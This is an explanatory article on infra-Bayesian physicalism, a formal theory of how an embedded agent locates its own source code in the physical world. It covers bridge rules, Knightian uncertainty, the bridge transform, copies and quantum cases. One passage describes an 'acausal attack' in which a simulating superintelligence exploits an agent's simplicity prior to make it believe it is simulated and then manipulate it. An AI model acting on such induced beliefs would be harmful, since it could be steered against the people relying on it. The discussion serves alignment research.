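# The agent's own source code in infra-Bayesian physicalism

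## The setting: agents, programs and physical worlds

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is a formal theory of how an agent that is part of the world should form beliefs and choose actions. The agent is a program with joint beliefs about physics and about what programs output, including its own source code. It looks for the places where the physical world runs that code and considers itself to be located there.

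Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published the theory in late 2021. They set out to solve naturalized induction, the problem of how to design a reasoner without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its environment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Kosoy was a research associate, named the problem. Daniel Filan interviewed Kosoy about the theory in 2022, in episode 14 of the podcast AXRP.

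Kosoy has since renamed the theory Formal Computational Realism, because that name fits better with the vocabulary of academic philosophy and because Kosoy came to think "infra-Bayesian" could be confusing. Kosoy considers ontic structural realism and Luciano Floridi's information realism the theory's nearest relatives in academic philosophy. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, an April 2025 post that revises part of the theory, uses the older name.

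### Cartesian agents and bridge rules

Formal models of artificial agents usually separate the agent from its environment and let the two interact only through the agent's actions and observations. Such an agent is called Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter.

The best-known example is AIXI, an idealised agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI gives every computable environment a starting weight that halves with each extra bit in the shortest program for that environment. Simpler environments therefore count for more, which makes the weighting a numerical form of Occam's razor. AIXI then reweights the environments by how well they predicted its observations so far, and takes the action with the highest expected reward under the updated weights. No real machine could do this, but AIXI serves as a definition of ideal behaviour.

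For AIXI, an environment is a rule that takes in the actions so far and returns probabilities for the next observation. The laws of physics don't have this form, because they describe fields or particles and don't mention the agent's camera or motors. Turning physics into an environment requires adding bridge rules, which translate, say, the quantum wavefunction of the universe into the pixel values the agent receives, and the agent's chosen action into the signals that reach its motors. The physics may be short and elegant, but Kosoy told Filan that the translation is "something monstrous".

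Kosoy and Appel argue that a longer description can set a reasoner back far more when it has to act than when it only has to predict. They are answering the objection that the extra length hardly matters, since picking out one computer in the universe might take a kilobyte, and a reasoner with AIXI's prior makes at most about a kilobyte's worth of bad predictions before it learns the rule. In a game that rewards the agent only for entering the right n-bit password, with unlimited tries, each extra bit doubles the expected guessing time. A description that is n bits longer can therefore require on the order of 2^n trials.

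Another objection is that Occam's razor itself works badly for a Cartesian agent. A bridge rule, which translates between the physical world and the agent's observations, probably takes more bits to specify than the laws of physics do, so a prior meant to favour simple laws ends up mostly favouring simple bridge rules. It also takes about as many bits to specify an interface to a robot as to a random clump of dust in outer space, so the agent initially considers it about equally plausible that it is either one.

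A Cartesian agent gives some weight to the odd hypothesis that physics changes when someone throws a towel over its camera and every pixel goes black. Under this hypothesis, ordinary physics holds until every pixel is black, and then the fine-structure constant (which sets the strength of electromagnetism) changes its value. "Every pixel is black" is a very short phrase in Cartesian vocabulary. If the exception adds ten bits, the hypothesis starts with about a thousandth of the weight of ordinary physics. Experience before the towel lands can't lower that fraction, because the two hypotheses predict the same things until then. The new constant could even be a simpler number than the old one, as Filan observed in the interview.

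A physicist would reject the rival hypothesis at once, because describing its exception in terms of particles would require an enormously long clause identifying one particular camera among all the matter in the universe. For the Cartesian agent, the exception adds almost no length, because the camera is already built into the language of its hypotheses.

A Cartesian agent also takes its own existence as an axiom, so it has no use for an account of where it came from. Events before its first observation are undefined, except as far as they show up in what it observes later. Humans, by contrast, can count evolution's explanation of their existence as evidence for the theory, and can then use the theory to predict, for example, that heavy use of antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria.

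Bridge rules can also make the agent vulnerable to manipulation. Kosoy and Appel describe an "acausal attack", in which a superintelligence in some hypothetical universe simulates our agent's surroundings in a way that makes the bridge rule from that universe to the agent's observations unusually short. Because the agent gives more weight to simpler hypotheses, it then considers it overwhelmingly likely that it is inside the simulation. The superintelligence can exploit this by making the simulated world diverge from ours at a moment of its choosing.

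The solution Kosoy described to Filan is to state hypotheses from a bird's-eye view, without any agent's inputs, and have the agent locate itself. The agent knows its own source code, so it can search the hypothetical universe for places where that code is running. If the hypothesis is true, the agent should expect to observe the inputs that the code receives there. Formalizing this requires a way to represent uncertainty about what programs output and a definition of what it means for the universe to run a given program.

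### Uncertainty without a single probability

Infra-Bayesian physicalism builds on an earlier theory, infra-Bayesianism, which replaces the single probability distribution of Bayesian reasoning with a set of distributions. The agent judges each option by its highest expected loss under any distribution in the set, and picks the option for which that loss is lowest. The set represents Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known odds from uncertainty without them.

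Suppose a lamp will come on either red or green, and the agent knows only that the probability of red is between 0.2 and 0.6. It can bet on green, and lose 10 if the lamp is red and nothing if it is green, or it can decline and lose 5 for certain. If the probability of red is p, the bet has an expected loss of 10p. The worst p in the range is 0.6, which gives an expected loss of 6, so the infra-Bayesian agent declines. An agent that averaged over the range would treat p as 0.4, expect to lose 4, and bet.

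An infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case over a set of distributions. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected loss will be no greater than the worst case it computed. An agent that averages over the set doesn't have this guarantee, because averaging reduces the set to a single distribution, and a Bayesian agent generally has guarantees only for environments that match something in its prior.

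Kosoy and Filan discussed an agent that sees one bit a day. The bits on even days follow a regularity that the agent could learn, but it knows nothing about the odd days. A Bayesian agent must still include a definite guess about the odd days in each of its hypotheses. If none of these guesses is right, a hypothesis that is wrong about the even days may happen to fit the odd days slightly better and gain weight, and the agent may never learn the truth about the even days. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold a hypothesis that makes predictions about the even days and leaves the odd days open.

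A physicalist agent is always in this position because it is part of the universe and cannot hold a complete description of something larger than itself. The full truth is therefore never among its detailed hypotheses. Puzzles about predictors have the same structure. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has simulated the agent and arranged the rewards according to the result, but the agent cannot simulate the predictor. In an earlier interview, Kosoy told Filan (2021) that infra-Bayesianism solves, in fully mathematical form, a large class of the puzzles that people invented updateless decision theory to solve. Updateless decision theory is the view that an agent should follow the policy that looks best from its prior.

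The physicalist theory uses a slightly more general object than a probability distribution. A contribution on a finite set X gives each element of X a non-negative number, with a total of at most one. It is an ordinary distribution when the total is one. The total can fall below one when the agent supposes something, because the agent removes the outcomes that contradict the supposition without rescaling the remaining numbers. For example, if red had 0.6 and green 0.4, supposing that the lamp is red leaves only the 0.6 for red. The missing 0.4 adds nothing to the expected loss, so it has the same effect as an outcome with a loss of zero.

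Kosoy and Appel then work with sets of contributions that meet these conditions:

- The set is closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary, so that a worst case always exists.
- It is convex: any weighted mixture of two members is a member.
- It is downward closed: lowering any of a member's numbers, though not below zero, gives another member.

When losses are non-negative, neither mixing nor lowering can raise the worst-case loss, so adding these extra members changes no decision. In the lamp example, with the mass on red on the horizontal axis and the mass on green on the vertical axis, the original distributions form a line from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.6, 0.4). Adding the points reached by lowering either mass or both fills this out to a pentagon, whose other corners are (0, 0.8), (0, 0) and (0.6, 0). The bet's loss is ten times the mass on red, and its maximum over the pentagon is still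 6.

In symbols, for a set Θ of this kind and a loss function f, the expected loss is

Θ(f) = max over θ in Θ of Σₓ θ(x) f(x).

The notation □X stands for the collection of all such sets on X that contain at least one genuine distribution. The extreme case is total ignorance within a subset A of X, written ⊤_A. The set ⊤_A contains every contribution that puts all its mass on A, and the expected loss under it is the largest loss in A.

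The original infra-Bayesian papers maximise the lowest expected utility, where this version minimises the highest expected loss. The difference is one of notation only.

### Programs, physical states and hypotheses

Fix a finite set R of programs and a finite set Σ of possible outputs. A computational universe, y, assigns an output to every program in R, and Γ = Σ^R is the set of all such assignments. Two programs with outputs 0 or 1 make four computational universes. If the programs are ordinary calculations, only one of the four is correct and the others are mathematically impossible, in the way that it is impossible for 7 × 9 to be 16. The agent keeps them all the same, since it has not done every calculation and cannot tell in advance which universe is the right one. (A program that never halts has no output to assign. Kosoy and Appel note the gap and judge that it does not matter much.)

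The physical side is a finite set Φ of states. A state can be a complete history of the world, such as every frame of a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change by a fixed rule). Different hypotheses can use different sets Φ. For example, one may describe the world in atoms and another in quantum fields.

A physicalist hypothesis consists of a choice of Φ and a joint belief Θ in □(Γ × Φ), which is a set of contributions over pairs of a computational universe and a physical state. The agent has a prior over such hypotheses. In the simplest version, this prior assigns a probability to each hypothesis, so Knightian uncertainty appears only within hypotheses. The definition of Φ does not have to refer to the agent's actions or observations, so the hypothesis contains no bridge rule and incurs no penalty for one.

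Entanglement connects the two halves of Θ. In this setting, entanglement (not the quantum kind) means that the physical state depends on what some program outputs. For example, suppose R contains a single program p, which outputs 0 or 1, and the physical world is a pocket calculator that runs p and has a screen showing 0 or 1. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about the output.

If the agent trusts the calculator, Θ allows mass only on "p outputs 0, screen shows 0" and "p outputs 1, screen shows 1". The agent can't predict the output or the screen, but it is sure that they match. If the agent thinks the screen is stuck at 0, Θ allows mass only on "p outputs 0, screen shows 0" and "p outputs 1, screen shows 0". A different output would then change nothing physical, so there is no entanglement. A worn calculator that shows the right digit nine times in ten lies between these cases. If p outputs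 0, the screen shows 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. These probabilities are reversed if p outputs 1, so the two distributions partly overlap.

A theory of physics is thus only half of a hypothesis. This is one reason the name "physicalism" is an awkward fit for infra-Bayesian physicalism. Kosoy has observed that the framework can even be viewed as a rejection of physicalism, since in it a physical theory has no meaning without beliefs about computable mathematics.

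### Which computations the world settles

For a given physical state, the manifest facts α are the subset of Γ containing the computational universes compatible with that state. When the trusted calculator shows 1, α is {1}, because the world would have looked different if p output 0. When the screen is stuck, α can be {0, 1}, because the world would have looked the same with either output. A smaller α means that the physical world rules out more computational universes, and so that more computations run in it.

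A computation is realized when its output is the same in every member of α. Suppose α contained one universe where 7 × 9 is 16 and another where it is 42. Then nothing physical could depend on the product. Nobody could have entered it into a working calculator or done it in their head, and there could be no grid of seven rows and nine columns with 63 things in it. In this sense, "running a program" covers any way the state of the world depends on the program's output, so no particular machine has to execute particular code.

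The world can also settle a joint fact about several programs without realizing any of them. Take two programs, p and q, each with output 0 or 1, and a device whose only trace in the world is a light that goes on when their outputs agree. If the light is on, α is the set of the two universes "both 0" and "both 1". Neither program counts as realized, because either output of each remains possible. To allow for such cases, Kosoy and Appel work with sets of universes rather than just lists of programs that ran.

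The rest of the theory works with pairs (y, α) where y is in α, which means that the true outputs are always among those that the world leaves open. With one program and two outputs there are four such pairs: output 0 or 1 with the program realized, and output 0 or 1 with the program unrealized. Unlike Φ, these pairs mean the same thing under every hypothesis. An agent that wants paperclips may discover that the best physics describes quantum fields and contains no paperclips, and preferences stated over Φ would then no longer refer to anything. Kosoy and Appel therefore define both losses and the effects of choosing a policy on the pairs. The bridge transform takes the agent from Θ to a belief about these pairs.

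The theory needs more than ordinary probability, because whether the world runs a program is a meaningful question only for an agent with Knightian uncertainty about what the program outputs. If the agent were certain from the start that p outputs 1, α could only be {1}, and p would count as realized under every hypothesis, with or without a calculator. Kosoy gives the example of asking whether the universe is running 2 + 2, to which the answer is always yes. According to Kosoy, roughly the same thing happens with any hypothesis that consists of a single distribution, even if it spreads its probability over several outputs.

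### A small agent

Kosoy and Appel's definitions are easier to follow with an example agent small enough to write out in full. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and two possible observations, r (a red light) and g (a green light). It acts, sees a light, acts again, and then stops.

- A history is what the agent has to go on when it acts: its past actions and observations. There are five histories: the empty one, 0r, 0g, 1r and 1g.
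- A destiny is a complete run, from the first action to the last. There are eight: 0r0, 0r1, 0g0, 0g1, 1r0, 1r1, 1g0 and 1g1.
- A policy gives an action for every history. With two choices for each of five histories, there are 2^5 = 32 policies.

The agent's source code is G, and G(h) is the computation of its action on history h. For example, G(0r) is the computation of what it does after taking action 0 and seeing red. In Kosoy and Appel's general setting, the agent also has a computer on which it can run other programs, so an action may be a command to run a program and the next observation may report the result. The small agent has no such computer. Its R consists of only the five computations G(h) and its Σ is the set of actions, so its Γ is exactly the set of 32 policies. The true computational universe is therefore the policy that G implements. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about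 this too, and before it chooses, it treats all 32 policies as possible.

A policy can be written as five digits, which give its actions on the empty history, 0r, 0g, 1r and 1g, in that order. Policy 01011 starts with action 0, then takes action 1 after red and action 0 after green. It would take action 1 on either history that begins with 1.

Suppose the world runs the agent's program on the empty history, where it returns 0, and then on 0r, where it returns 1, and on no other history. These two runs fix the first two digits and leave the other three free, so α consists of the eight policies that begin with 01. If there are two copies of the agent, and the second sees green and answers 0, that run also fixes the third digit, leaving four policies in α. In a world that never runs the program, α contains all 32 policies. The physicalist agent can consider this last world like any other, whereas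 a Cartesian agent cannot state the hypothesis that it does not exist.

Some of the 32 policies differ only at histories that an agent never reaches if it follows either policy and remembers its past correctly. For example, 01011 and 01000 differ only at 1r and 1g, but both start with action 0. G(1r) is still a well-defined computation. Anyone with a copy of the code could run it on 1r, which would give the program a record of an action it never took.

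## How the agent finds its own program in the world

### The agent as a list of programs

The small agent has two actions and its programs have two possible outputs, so one program can compute its action on a history. An agent with more actions than output symbols needs several programs per history. For example, if outputs are bits and the agent has eight actions, its action on history h takes three programs, one for each bit. Kosoy and Appel write ⌜G(h)⌝ for the M programs that together compute the action on h. They assume that R contains these programs for every history and fix a decoding function, dec, which turns M output symbols into an action.

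Since a computational universe y assigns an output to every program in R, it also determines what the agent does on every history. If p₁, …, p_M are the programs in ⌜G(h)⌝, the agent's action on h in universe y is

G^y(h) = dec(y(p₁), …, y(p_M)).

Suppose the three programs output 1, 0 and 1 in y, and dec reads them as a binary number. Then G^y(h) is action 5. The small agent needs no decoding, so in universe 01011, G^y(0r) is the second digit, 1.

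Nothing else in the model singles out the agent. The set Φ of physical states contains no object labeled "agent", and no camera or motors belonging to one. The code may run on a chip under one hypothesis, in a brain under another, and nowhere under a third, but the list of programs is the same under all three. To write the list, the agent needs only its own source code, which it can get by quining (a standard technique by which a program obtains a copy of its own text).

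The world can run G without containing that text. Kosoy and Appel proved that if one program's output is a fixed function of other programs' outputs, the agent can leave that program out of R and work out afterwards whether the world determines its output. One example is a translation of G into another programming language. If a hypothesis treats the two as equivalent, a machine that runs the translation also runs G. Similarly, if a predictor fills a box with money according to what G does on h, the contents of the box depend on G(h), so the world runs G on h, whatever method the predictor used.

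### The bridge transform

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explained informally to Filan that the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program given a different output. When the two versions of the world partly overlap, the size of the overlap determines how likely the program is to be running.

The bridge transform makes this precise. It takes a hypothesis Θ, a belief about pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x is a physical state. It returns Br(Θ), a belief about triples (y, α, x), where α is the set of computational universes that the physical world leaves open. A contribution θ over triples belongs to Br(Θ) if it passes two tests.

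One test is that θ puts mass only on triples in which y is in α. Kosoy and Appel write elΓ for the set of pairs (y, α) with y in α, so the condition is

supp θ ⊆ elΓ × Φ,

where supp θ, the support of θ, is the set of triples with positive mass.

The other test involves swapping one computational universe for another. Take any function s from Γ to Γ. In every triple, replace y with s(y). If the new universe s(y) is not in α, delete that triple's mass. Then forget α, which leaves a contribution over pairs. This contribution must belong to the original Θ, and the same must hold for every choice of s. In symbols,

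pr χ (s × id)_* θ ∈ Θ for every s: Γ → Γ.

Read from right to left, (s × id)_* makes the replacement, χ deletes the mass outside elΓ × Φ, and pr forgets α.

For the trusted calculator, Θ allows mass only where the screen matches p's output. Consider the proposal that p outputs 0, the screen shows 0 and the world does not run p. This puts all the mass on the triple (0, {0, 1}, screen 0). Now let s send every universe to 1. Since α = {0, 1} contains 1, the swap test deletes nothing, and all the mass moves to "p outputs 1, screen shows 0". The proposal fails because Θ does not allow mass there.

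If α is {0} instead, the same swap deletes all the mass. The contribution that is zero everywhere belongs to every Θ, so this proposal passes, and p counts as realized. But when the screen is stuck at 0, Θ allows "p outputs 1, screen shows 0", so the proposal that the world does not run p also passes.

The function s can also leave every universe as it is, in which case the test requires that θ, without its information about α, was already in Θ. Kosoy and Appel proved that forgetting α in Br(Θ) gives back exactly Θ, so the bridge transform adds beliefs about what the world settles without changing the agent's earlier beliefs.

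The procedure is the same with many programs. Suppose the small agent is in a world where the light is always red. If its policy is 01011, it takes action 0, sees red and takes action 1, so the physical state is the destiny 0r1. The set α cannot contain all sixteen policies that begin with 0, because one of them is 00000, and a swap would move the mass onto "policy 00000, destiny 0r1". Θ forbids this pair because policy 00000 would have produced 0r0. The largest α that passes consists of the eight policies that begin with 01. The agent's program therefore runs on the empty history and on 0r, and this physics does not require it to run on any other history.

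Kosoy and Appel interpret the swap test as a freedom to modify the computational universe as long as the facts that physics settles stay the same. They add that this interpretation was not their original motivation for the definition, which they justify mostly by its mathematical properties. For example, if the agent treats the manifest facts as the physical state and applies the transform again, it finds the same facts.

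*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later post, questions whether the swap test should allow every function s. A computational universe is a list of outputs for separate programs, but some of these functions change the whole list at once. The post says that allowing them "doesn't feel fully principled as of now". Its results mainly require that, for any two universes, some s maps the first to the second, so they might still hold if the definition changed.

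### Why a program might always be running

The swap test can show that a program must be running, but never that it isn't. If a triple passes, it still passes after α shrinks, as long as α still contains y. With the stuck screen, for example, (0, {0, 1}, screen 0) passes, and so does (0, {0}, screen 0).

Kosoy and Appel accept this because any description of the world might leave something out. Suppose the stuck calculator's screen is broken but its chip works. A description of only the screen gives no sign of p, but a finer one that includes the chip's voltages shows that p is running. If the coarse description had ruled p out, learning more about the calculator would have contradicted it. The agent can never be sure it has reached the finest description. In the interview, Kosoy went down the scale from tennis balls to bacteria to quantum fields, and suggested that something smaller still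 might encode computations nobody knows about.

A finer description of the world doesn't always reveal more programs. Suppose it adds only the colour of the calculator's case, and the colour depends on programs only through what the coarse description already contains. Then, by Kosoy and Appel's theorem, the beliefs about realized computations stay the same.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls this operation the liberal bridge transform, to distinguish it from a conservative version that does not automatically allow for every program to be running.

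### When the world shows the output only some of the time

Most devices fall somewhere between perfectly reliable and completely stuck. Suppose a calculator has worn unevenly. When p outputs 0, its screen shows 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. When p outputs 1, the screen shows 0 with probability 0.2 and 1 with probability 0.8. The agent is totally ignorant of p's output.

Total variation distance is the usual measure of how far apart two distributions are. It equals one minus their overlap, which is the sum, over all states, of the smaller of the two probabilities. Here the smaller probabilities are 0.2 for screen 0 and 0.1 for screen 1, so the overlap is 0.3 and the distance is 0.7.

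Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 2.6 covers any case with one program, two possible outputs and total ignorance about which is correct. If φ(0) and φ(1) are the distributions over physical states for the two outputs, the upper probability that the program is unrealized is

1 − d_TV(φ(0), φ(1)),

where d_TV is the total variation distance. An upper probability is the highest probability that the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows. For the worn calculator it is 0.3.

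*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* proves this by constructing a contribution that reaches the limit. With the calculator's numbers, and p outputting 0, it has three parts:

| Screen | α | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0, 1} (unrealized) | 0.2 |
| 1 | {0, 1} (unrealized) | 0.1 |
| 0 | {0} (realized) | 0.7 |

If s leaves output 0 unchanged, forgetting α gives 0.9 on screen 0 and 0.1 on screen 1, as Θ requires when p outputs 0. If s changes 0 to 1, the test deletes the 0.7, because 1 is not in {0}. The remaining 0.2 on screen 0 and 0.1 on screen 1 do not exceed the 0.2 and 0.8 that Θ allows when p outputs 1, so the contribution passes.

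No contribution can have more than 0.3 unrealized mass in total. A swap that sends everything to 1 would move all the unrealized mass at screen 0 onto "p outputs 1, screen shows 0", where Θ allows at most 0.2. Similarly, a swap that sends everything to 0 limits the unrealized mass at screen 1 to 0.1.

The calculator behaves as if it displayed the true output of p with probability 0.7 and otherwise ignored p and showed 0 two times in three. The probability that the screen shows 0 is then 0.7 + 0.3 × ⅔ = 0.9 when p outputs 0, and 0.3 × ⅔ = 0.2 when p outputs 1. Kosoy and Appel proved that any such account of these two distributions must have the calculator depend on p at least 0.7 of the time.

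The program may still run more often than that. The lower probability that p is unrealized is zero, since something smaller than the screen might depend on p. The upper probability that p is realized is therefore 1. The upper probability that p is unrealized is 0.3, so the two add up to 1.3. Sums above 1 are normal in worst-case reasoning, because different members of the set can reach the two maximums.

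An agent with several hypotheses must apply the transform to each one before combining them. Suppose it gives equal weight to a trusted calculator and to one that always displays the wrong digit. The screen depends on p under either hypothesis, so p is realized. But if the agent first mixed the two hypotheses into one, the screen could show 0 half the time and 1 half the time regardless of p's output, and the dependence would disappear. Kosoy and Appel therefore transform each hypothesis separately, discard its physical states and then average the results with the weights from the prior. This also means the agent never has to combine physical states from hypotheses that describe the world in different terms.

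### The red room

In the 2022 interview, Kosoy used the example of an agent that wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. If it sees the room, it will lift either its left or right hand. The relevant computation is the agent's own program with "red room" as the input and "left" or "right" as the output.

The agent considers what the physical world would be like under each output. Suppose that, according to the hypothesis, a robot with this program stands in a red room. The robot's left hand is in the air if the program outputs "left", and its right hand is in the air if the program outputs "right". These are different physical states, so the world runs the program with the red room as input. This is what it means for the hypothesis to predict that the agent will see a red room.

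If instead the hypothesis puts the robot in a green room, what the robot does with its hand depends on the program's output for the input "green room". Changing the output for "red room" would not affect the robot's movement, so under this hypothesis the agent has no reason to expect to see red.

The same reasoning applies to probabilities. Suppose an experimenter switches the robot on in a red room with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it off with both hands down. If the program's output is "left", the robot raises its left hand with probability 0.7 and is off with probability 0.3. If the output is "right", it raises its right hand with probability 0.7 and is again off with probability 0.3. The two distributions overlap only in the 0.3 for the robot being off, so the program runs on "red room" with probability at least 0.7, the same figure as for the worn calculator.

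The agent never has to describe a camera or say which patterns of light count as red. Filan suggested that this check takes the place of a bridge rule, and Kosoy agreed. The translation from physics to experience remains, since the hypothesis must still describe a world in which a robot's movements depend on the program in the right way. But that dependence is now part of the robot's description, as it would be for any other machine.

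The check also connects the agent's experience to its beliefs. If the agent has seen a red room, the true hypothesis must be one in which the world runs the agent's program on that input. Formally, the agent keeps the other hypotheses and chooses a complete policy in advance, including what to do in a red room. That part of the policy makes no difference under hypotheses in which the program doesn't run on "red room", so the hypotheses in which it does largely determine what the agent does there. Kosoy told Filan that the agent can, more or less, ignore a world in which it doesn't exist.

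### Why the agent must not predict itself

All these examples assumed total ignorance about the program's output. The stuck calculator shows what goes wrong if we instead use a single distribution, as an ordinary Bayesian might, such as a probability of 0.5 for each output.

The screen always shows 0, so the single distribution puts 0.5 on "p outputs 0, screen shows 0" and 0.5 on "p outputs 1, screen shows 0". Suppose that 0.1 of the mass on output 0 belongs to the case in which p is unrealized. A swap that sends every universe to 1 adds this 0.1 to the 0.5 already on output 1. That makes 0.6 on "p outputs 1, screen shows 0", but the hypothesis allows only 0.5. Any amount greater than zero would also exceed the limit, so none of the mass on output 0 can belong to the unrealized case. The same argument works for output 1.

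The Bayesian agent must therefore conclude that the world runs p, even though that world contains only a screen that never changes. The argument applies to contributions with a total of one. The breakdown is not quite complete, because contributions with a smaller total can still leave p unrealized, such as one with 0.5 on output 0 and nothing on output 1.

Total ignorance avoids the problem because it doesn't limit how much mass each output can have. Θ contains a distribution with all its mass on output 0 and another with all its mass on output 1, so a swap can move all the mass from one output to the other.

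When the program is the agent's own, using a single distribution also leads to bad decisions. To evaluate an action, the agent supposes that its program outputs that action. This supposition removes probability mass, and the removed mass counts as zero loss, as in the lamp example.

Suppose lifting the left hand gives a loss of 1 and lifting the right hand gives a loss of 5. The agent is 90% confident that it will lift the left. If it supposes that it lifts the left, a probability mass of 0.9 remains, and the expected loss is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If it supposes that it lifts the right, a mass of 0.1 remains, and the expected loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The agent therefore lifts its right hand, even though the loss is five times as large, because it considered that action unlikely. If it had been certain of lifting the left, no mass would remain when it supposed that it lifts the right, and the expected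 loss would be zero. Infra-Bayesians use the term "Nirvana" for cases where the agent does something that its hypothesis ruled out, which the calculation treats as the best possible result.

With Knightian uncertainty about its own output, the agent can assign a full mass of one to either action. The expected losses are then 1 and 5, so it lifts its left hand. The agent needs this uncertainty even if it is a simple program whose behaviour an outsider could easily predict, because it can settle what it will do only by choosing.

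### How many copies

A hypothesis can contain several machines that run the agent's program. Filan asked Kosoy how the theory treats them, since people disagree about how to count copies in anthropics, the study of how to reason from the fact of one's own existence. Some think a universe with ten copies of a person should count ten times as much as a universe with one when that person wonders which universe they are in. Others think the two should count equally.

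The number of identical copies makes no difference to Kosoy's agents. If one robot in a red room lifts its left hand, α contains only computational universes in which the program outputs "left" for "red room". Eighty robots in identical red rooms all lift the same hand, because they run the same program on the same input. Their actions rule out exactly the same universes as the one robot's action, and α does not include the number of copies.

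Kosoy also argued that the number of copies isn't well defined. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies of an AI, and perhaps they are still two copies when they stand side by side. But some computers calculate every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays, and it is much less clear whether these contain two copies. A computer with thicker wires raises a similar question, since it runs the same computation with more matter.

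The argument shows that counting copies has unclear cases, but on its own it doesn't show that the number is irrelevant. People can reasonably care how many clouds are in the sky without knowing exactly where one cloud ends and the next begins. Someone who thinks ten copies matter more than one could try to give partial credit to the redundant computer, but they would need a richer notion of what the world settles than a set of computational universes.

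Extra copies can matter indirectly, by making the program more likely to run at all. If the experimenter has two robots and switches each on independently with probability 0.7, both stay off with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the upper probability that the world doesn't run the program on "red room" falls from 0.3 with one robot to 0.09 with two. Once at least one robot is certain to be on, adding others has no effect.

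Copies with different histories count separately. When one robot sees a red room and another sees a green one, the world determines the program's output on two different inputs. The agent has two experiences in the same universe, and its policy has consequences in both rooms. Kosoy told Filan that there are two copies in this sense, though there is no count of copies within the red branch or the green one.

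At the extreme, a universe might run the agent's program on every possible history. A hypothesis describing such a universe makes no useful predictions, since the agent sees everything somewhere in it. Kosoy and Appel expect such hypotheses to have little influence on the agent, because every observation occurs whatever policy it chooses, so the choice hardly affects the loss. They note possible exceptions, such as a loss that depends only on actions, but consider them contrived.

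Quantum mechanics is a test case for how the theory counts copies of the agent. In the interview, Kosoy described preliminary work in which every measurable quantity has a single value and only unusual experiments on oneself would produce several copies. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* works this out for a toy agent that consists of a policy and a memory tape. The agent and its surroundings evolve together by the ordinary quantum rules, with no collapse when the agent observes something. The physical state lists the result of every possible measurement on the whole system. Each result has its usual quantum probability, but the correlations between results are subject to Knightian uncertainty, as is the agent's policy.

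The post shows that the agent can exist on two histories at once, even in a very small case. The agent measures a qubit, a quantum system with two possible readings, and then takes action a or b. In the textbook account, only one reading occurs. But the physical state also includes measurements on the qubit and the agent's memory together, and one of these has three possible results:

| What the agent does after the two readings | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
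|---|---|---|---|
| a after both | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a after one, b after the other | ¼ | ½ | ¼ |
| b after both | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the agent's policy is to take action a after either reading, so that result 1 is certain. If the world doesn't settle the action after one of the readings, α must contain another policy. Under the swap test, each of the two policies that take a after one reading and b after the other can have a mass of at most ¼, and the policy that always takes b can have none, so together they have at most ½. Therefore, with probability at least ½, the world settles what the agent does after each reading, and both versions of the agent exist.

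The post therefore describes the result as a form of the many-worlds interpretation. It also proves a weaker agreement with the textbook account. The upper probability that no version of the agent makes an observation is close to 1 if the usual quantum rules make that observation very unlikely, and close to 0 if they make it very likely. The post uses the upper probability that an observation does not occur because the upper probability that it does occur is always 1, for the same reason that a stuck calculator might be running p.

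### Whether it depends on who is asking

The bridge transform starts from Θ, which is somebody's belief, so two people who look at the same calculator may disagree about which programs it runs. This conflicts with the aim of physicalism, which is supposed to describe the world without giving any observer a special place.

Kosoy and Appel raise this objection themselves. They proved that if Θ is certain of some fact about the computational universe, then every α in Br(Θ) contains only universes in which the fact holds. If the calculator's screen is stuck, p may be unrealized for an observer who doesn't know what p outputs, but it is realized for one who has worked out that p outputs 1.

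Kosoy and Appel reply that the observer who knows the output is also part of the physical world. If an agent has learned that p outputs 1, its memory differs from what it would have been if p had output 0. The world therefore depends on p through the agent's memory, even if it doesn't through the calculator. A second agent who knows that the first is rational and will learn this fact should agree that the fact is manifest. Kosoy and Appel conclude only that manifest facts are possibly objective in some sense.

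The reply is strongest when the hypothesis describes the world the knowledgeable agent lives in. But the agent may also consider a completely empty hypothetical universe. If it is already certain that 7 × 9 is 63, the bridge transform makes that multiplication realized in the empty universe too, even though there are no calculators or memories there. The agent's own knowledge seems to have affected its description of a different universe.

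The 2025 revision makes the connection between knowledge and realization part of the definition of a hypothesis. If a hypothesis leaves universes 1, 2 and 3 open and allows 1 to be the correct one, it must also allow 2 or 3 to be correct. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives the example that a hypothesis cannot include the knowledge that 7 × 9 = 63 unless the multiplication happens somewhere. Even with this explicit rule, an agent that begins with more mathematical certainty will regard more computations as realized.

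Partial knowledge has a weaker effect. Someone can know that the product of two large odd numbers is odd without multiplying them. Knowing this removes the even answers from α but leaves many odd ones, so the multiplication remains unrealized. The revision uses this distinction so that an agent can estimate what a suffering person would feel without simulating the person in enough detail to create the suffering.

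Kosoy hopes to settle the question of objectivity with an agreement theorem. The best-known result of this kind, by the economist Robert Aumann, shows that rational people with the same prior cannot knowingly disagree about the probability of an event. Kosoy told Filan that the theorem does not apply to Cartesian agents, because each one's prior describes the world from its own point of view. An AI and its user could see the same evidence, yet the AI alone might conclude that it was in a simulation. Kosoy conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe would have to agree.

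## What it means for the program to follow a policy

To choose a policy, an agent has to compare what would happen under each one. For a Cartesian agent this is easy to define, because its environment is a rule that accepts any sequence of actions. A physicalist agent's actions are the outputs of G, and G is a fixed program with fixed outputs. If G implements policy 01011, then "G follows 00011" is mathematically false, like "7 × 9 is 16". The agent still needs to work out what would happen if G followed 00011.

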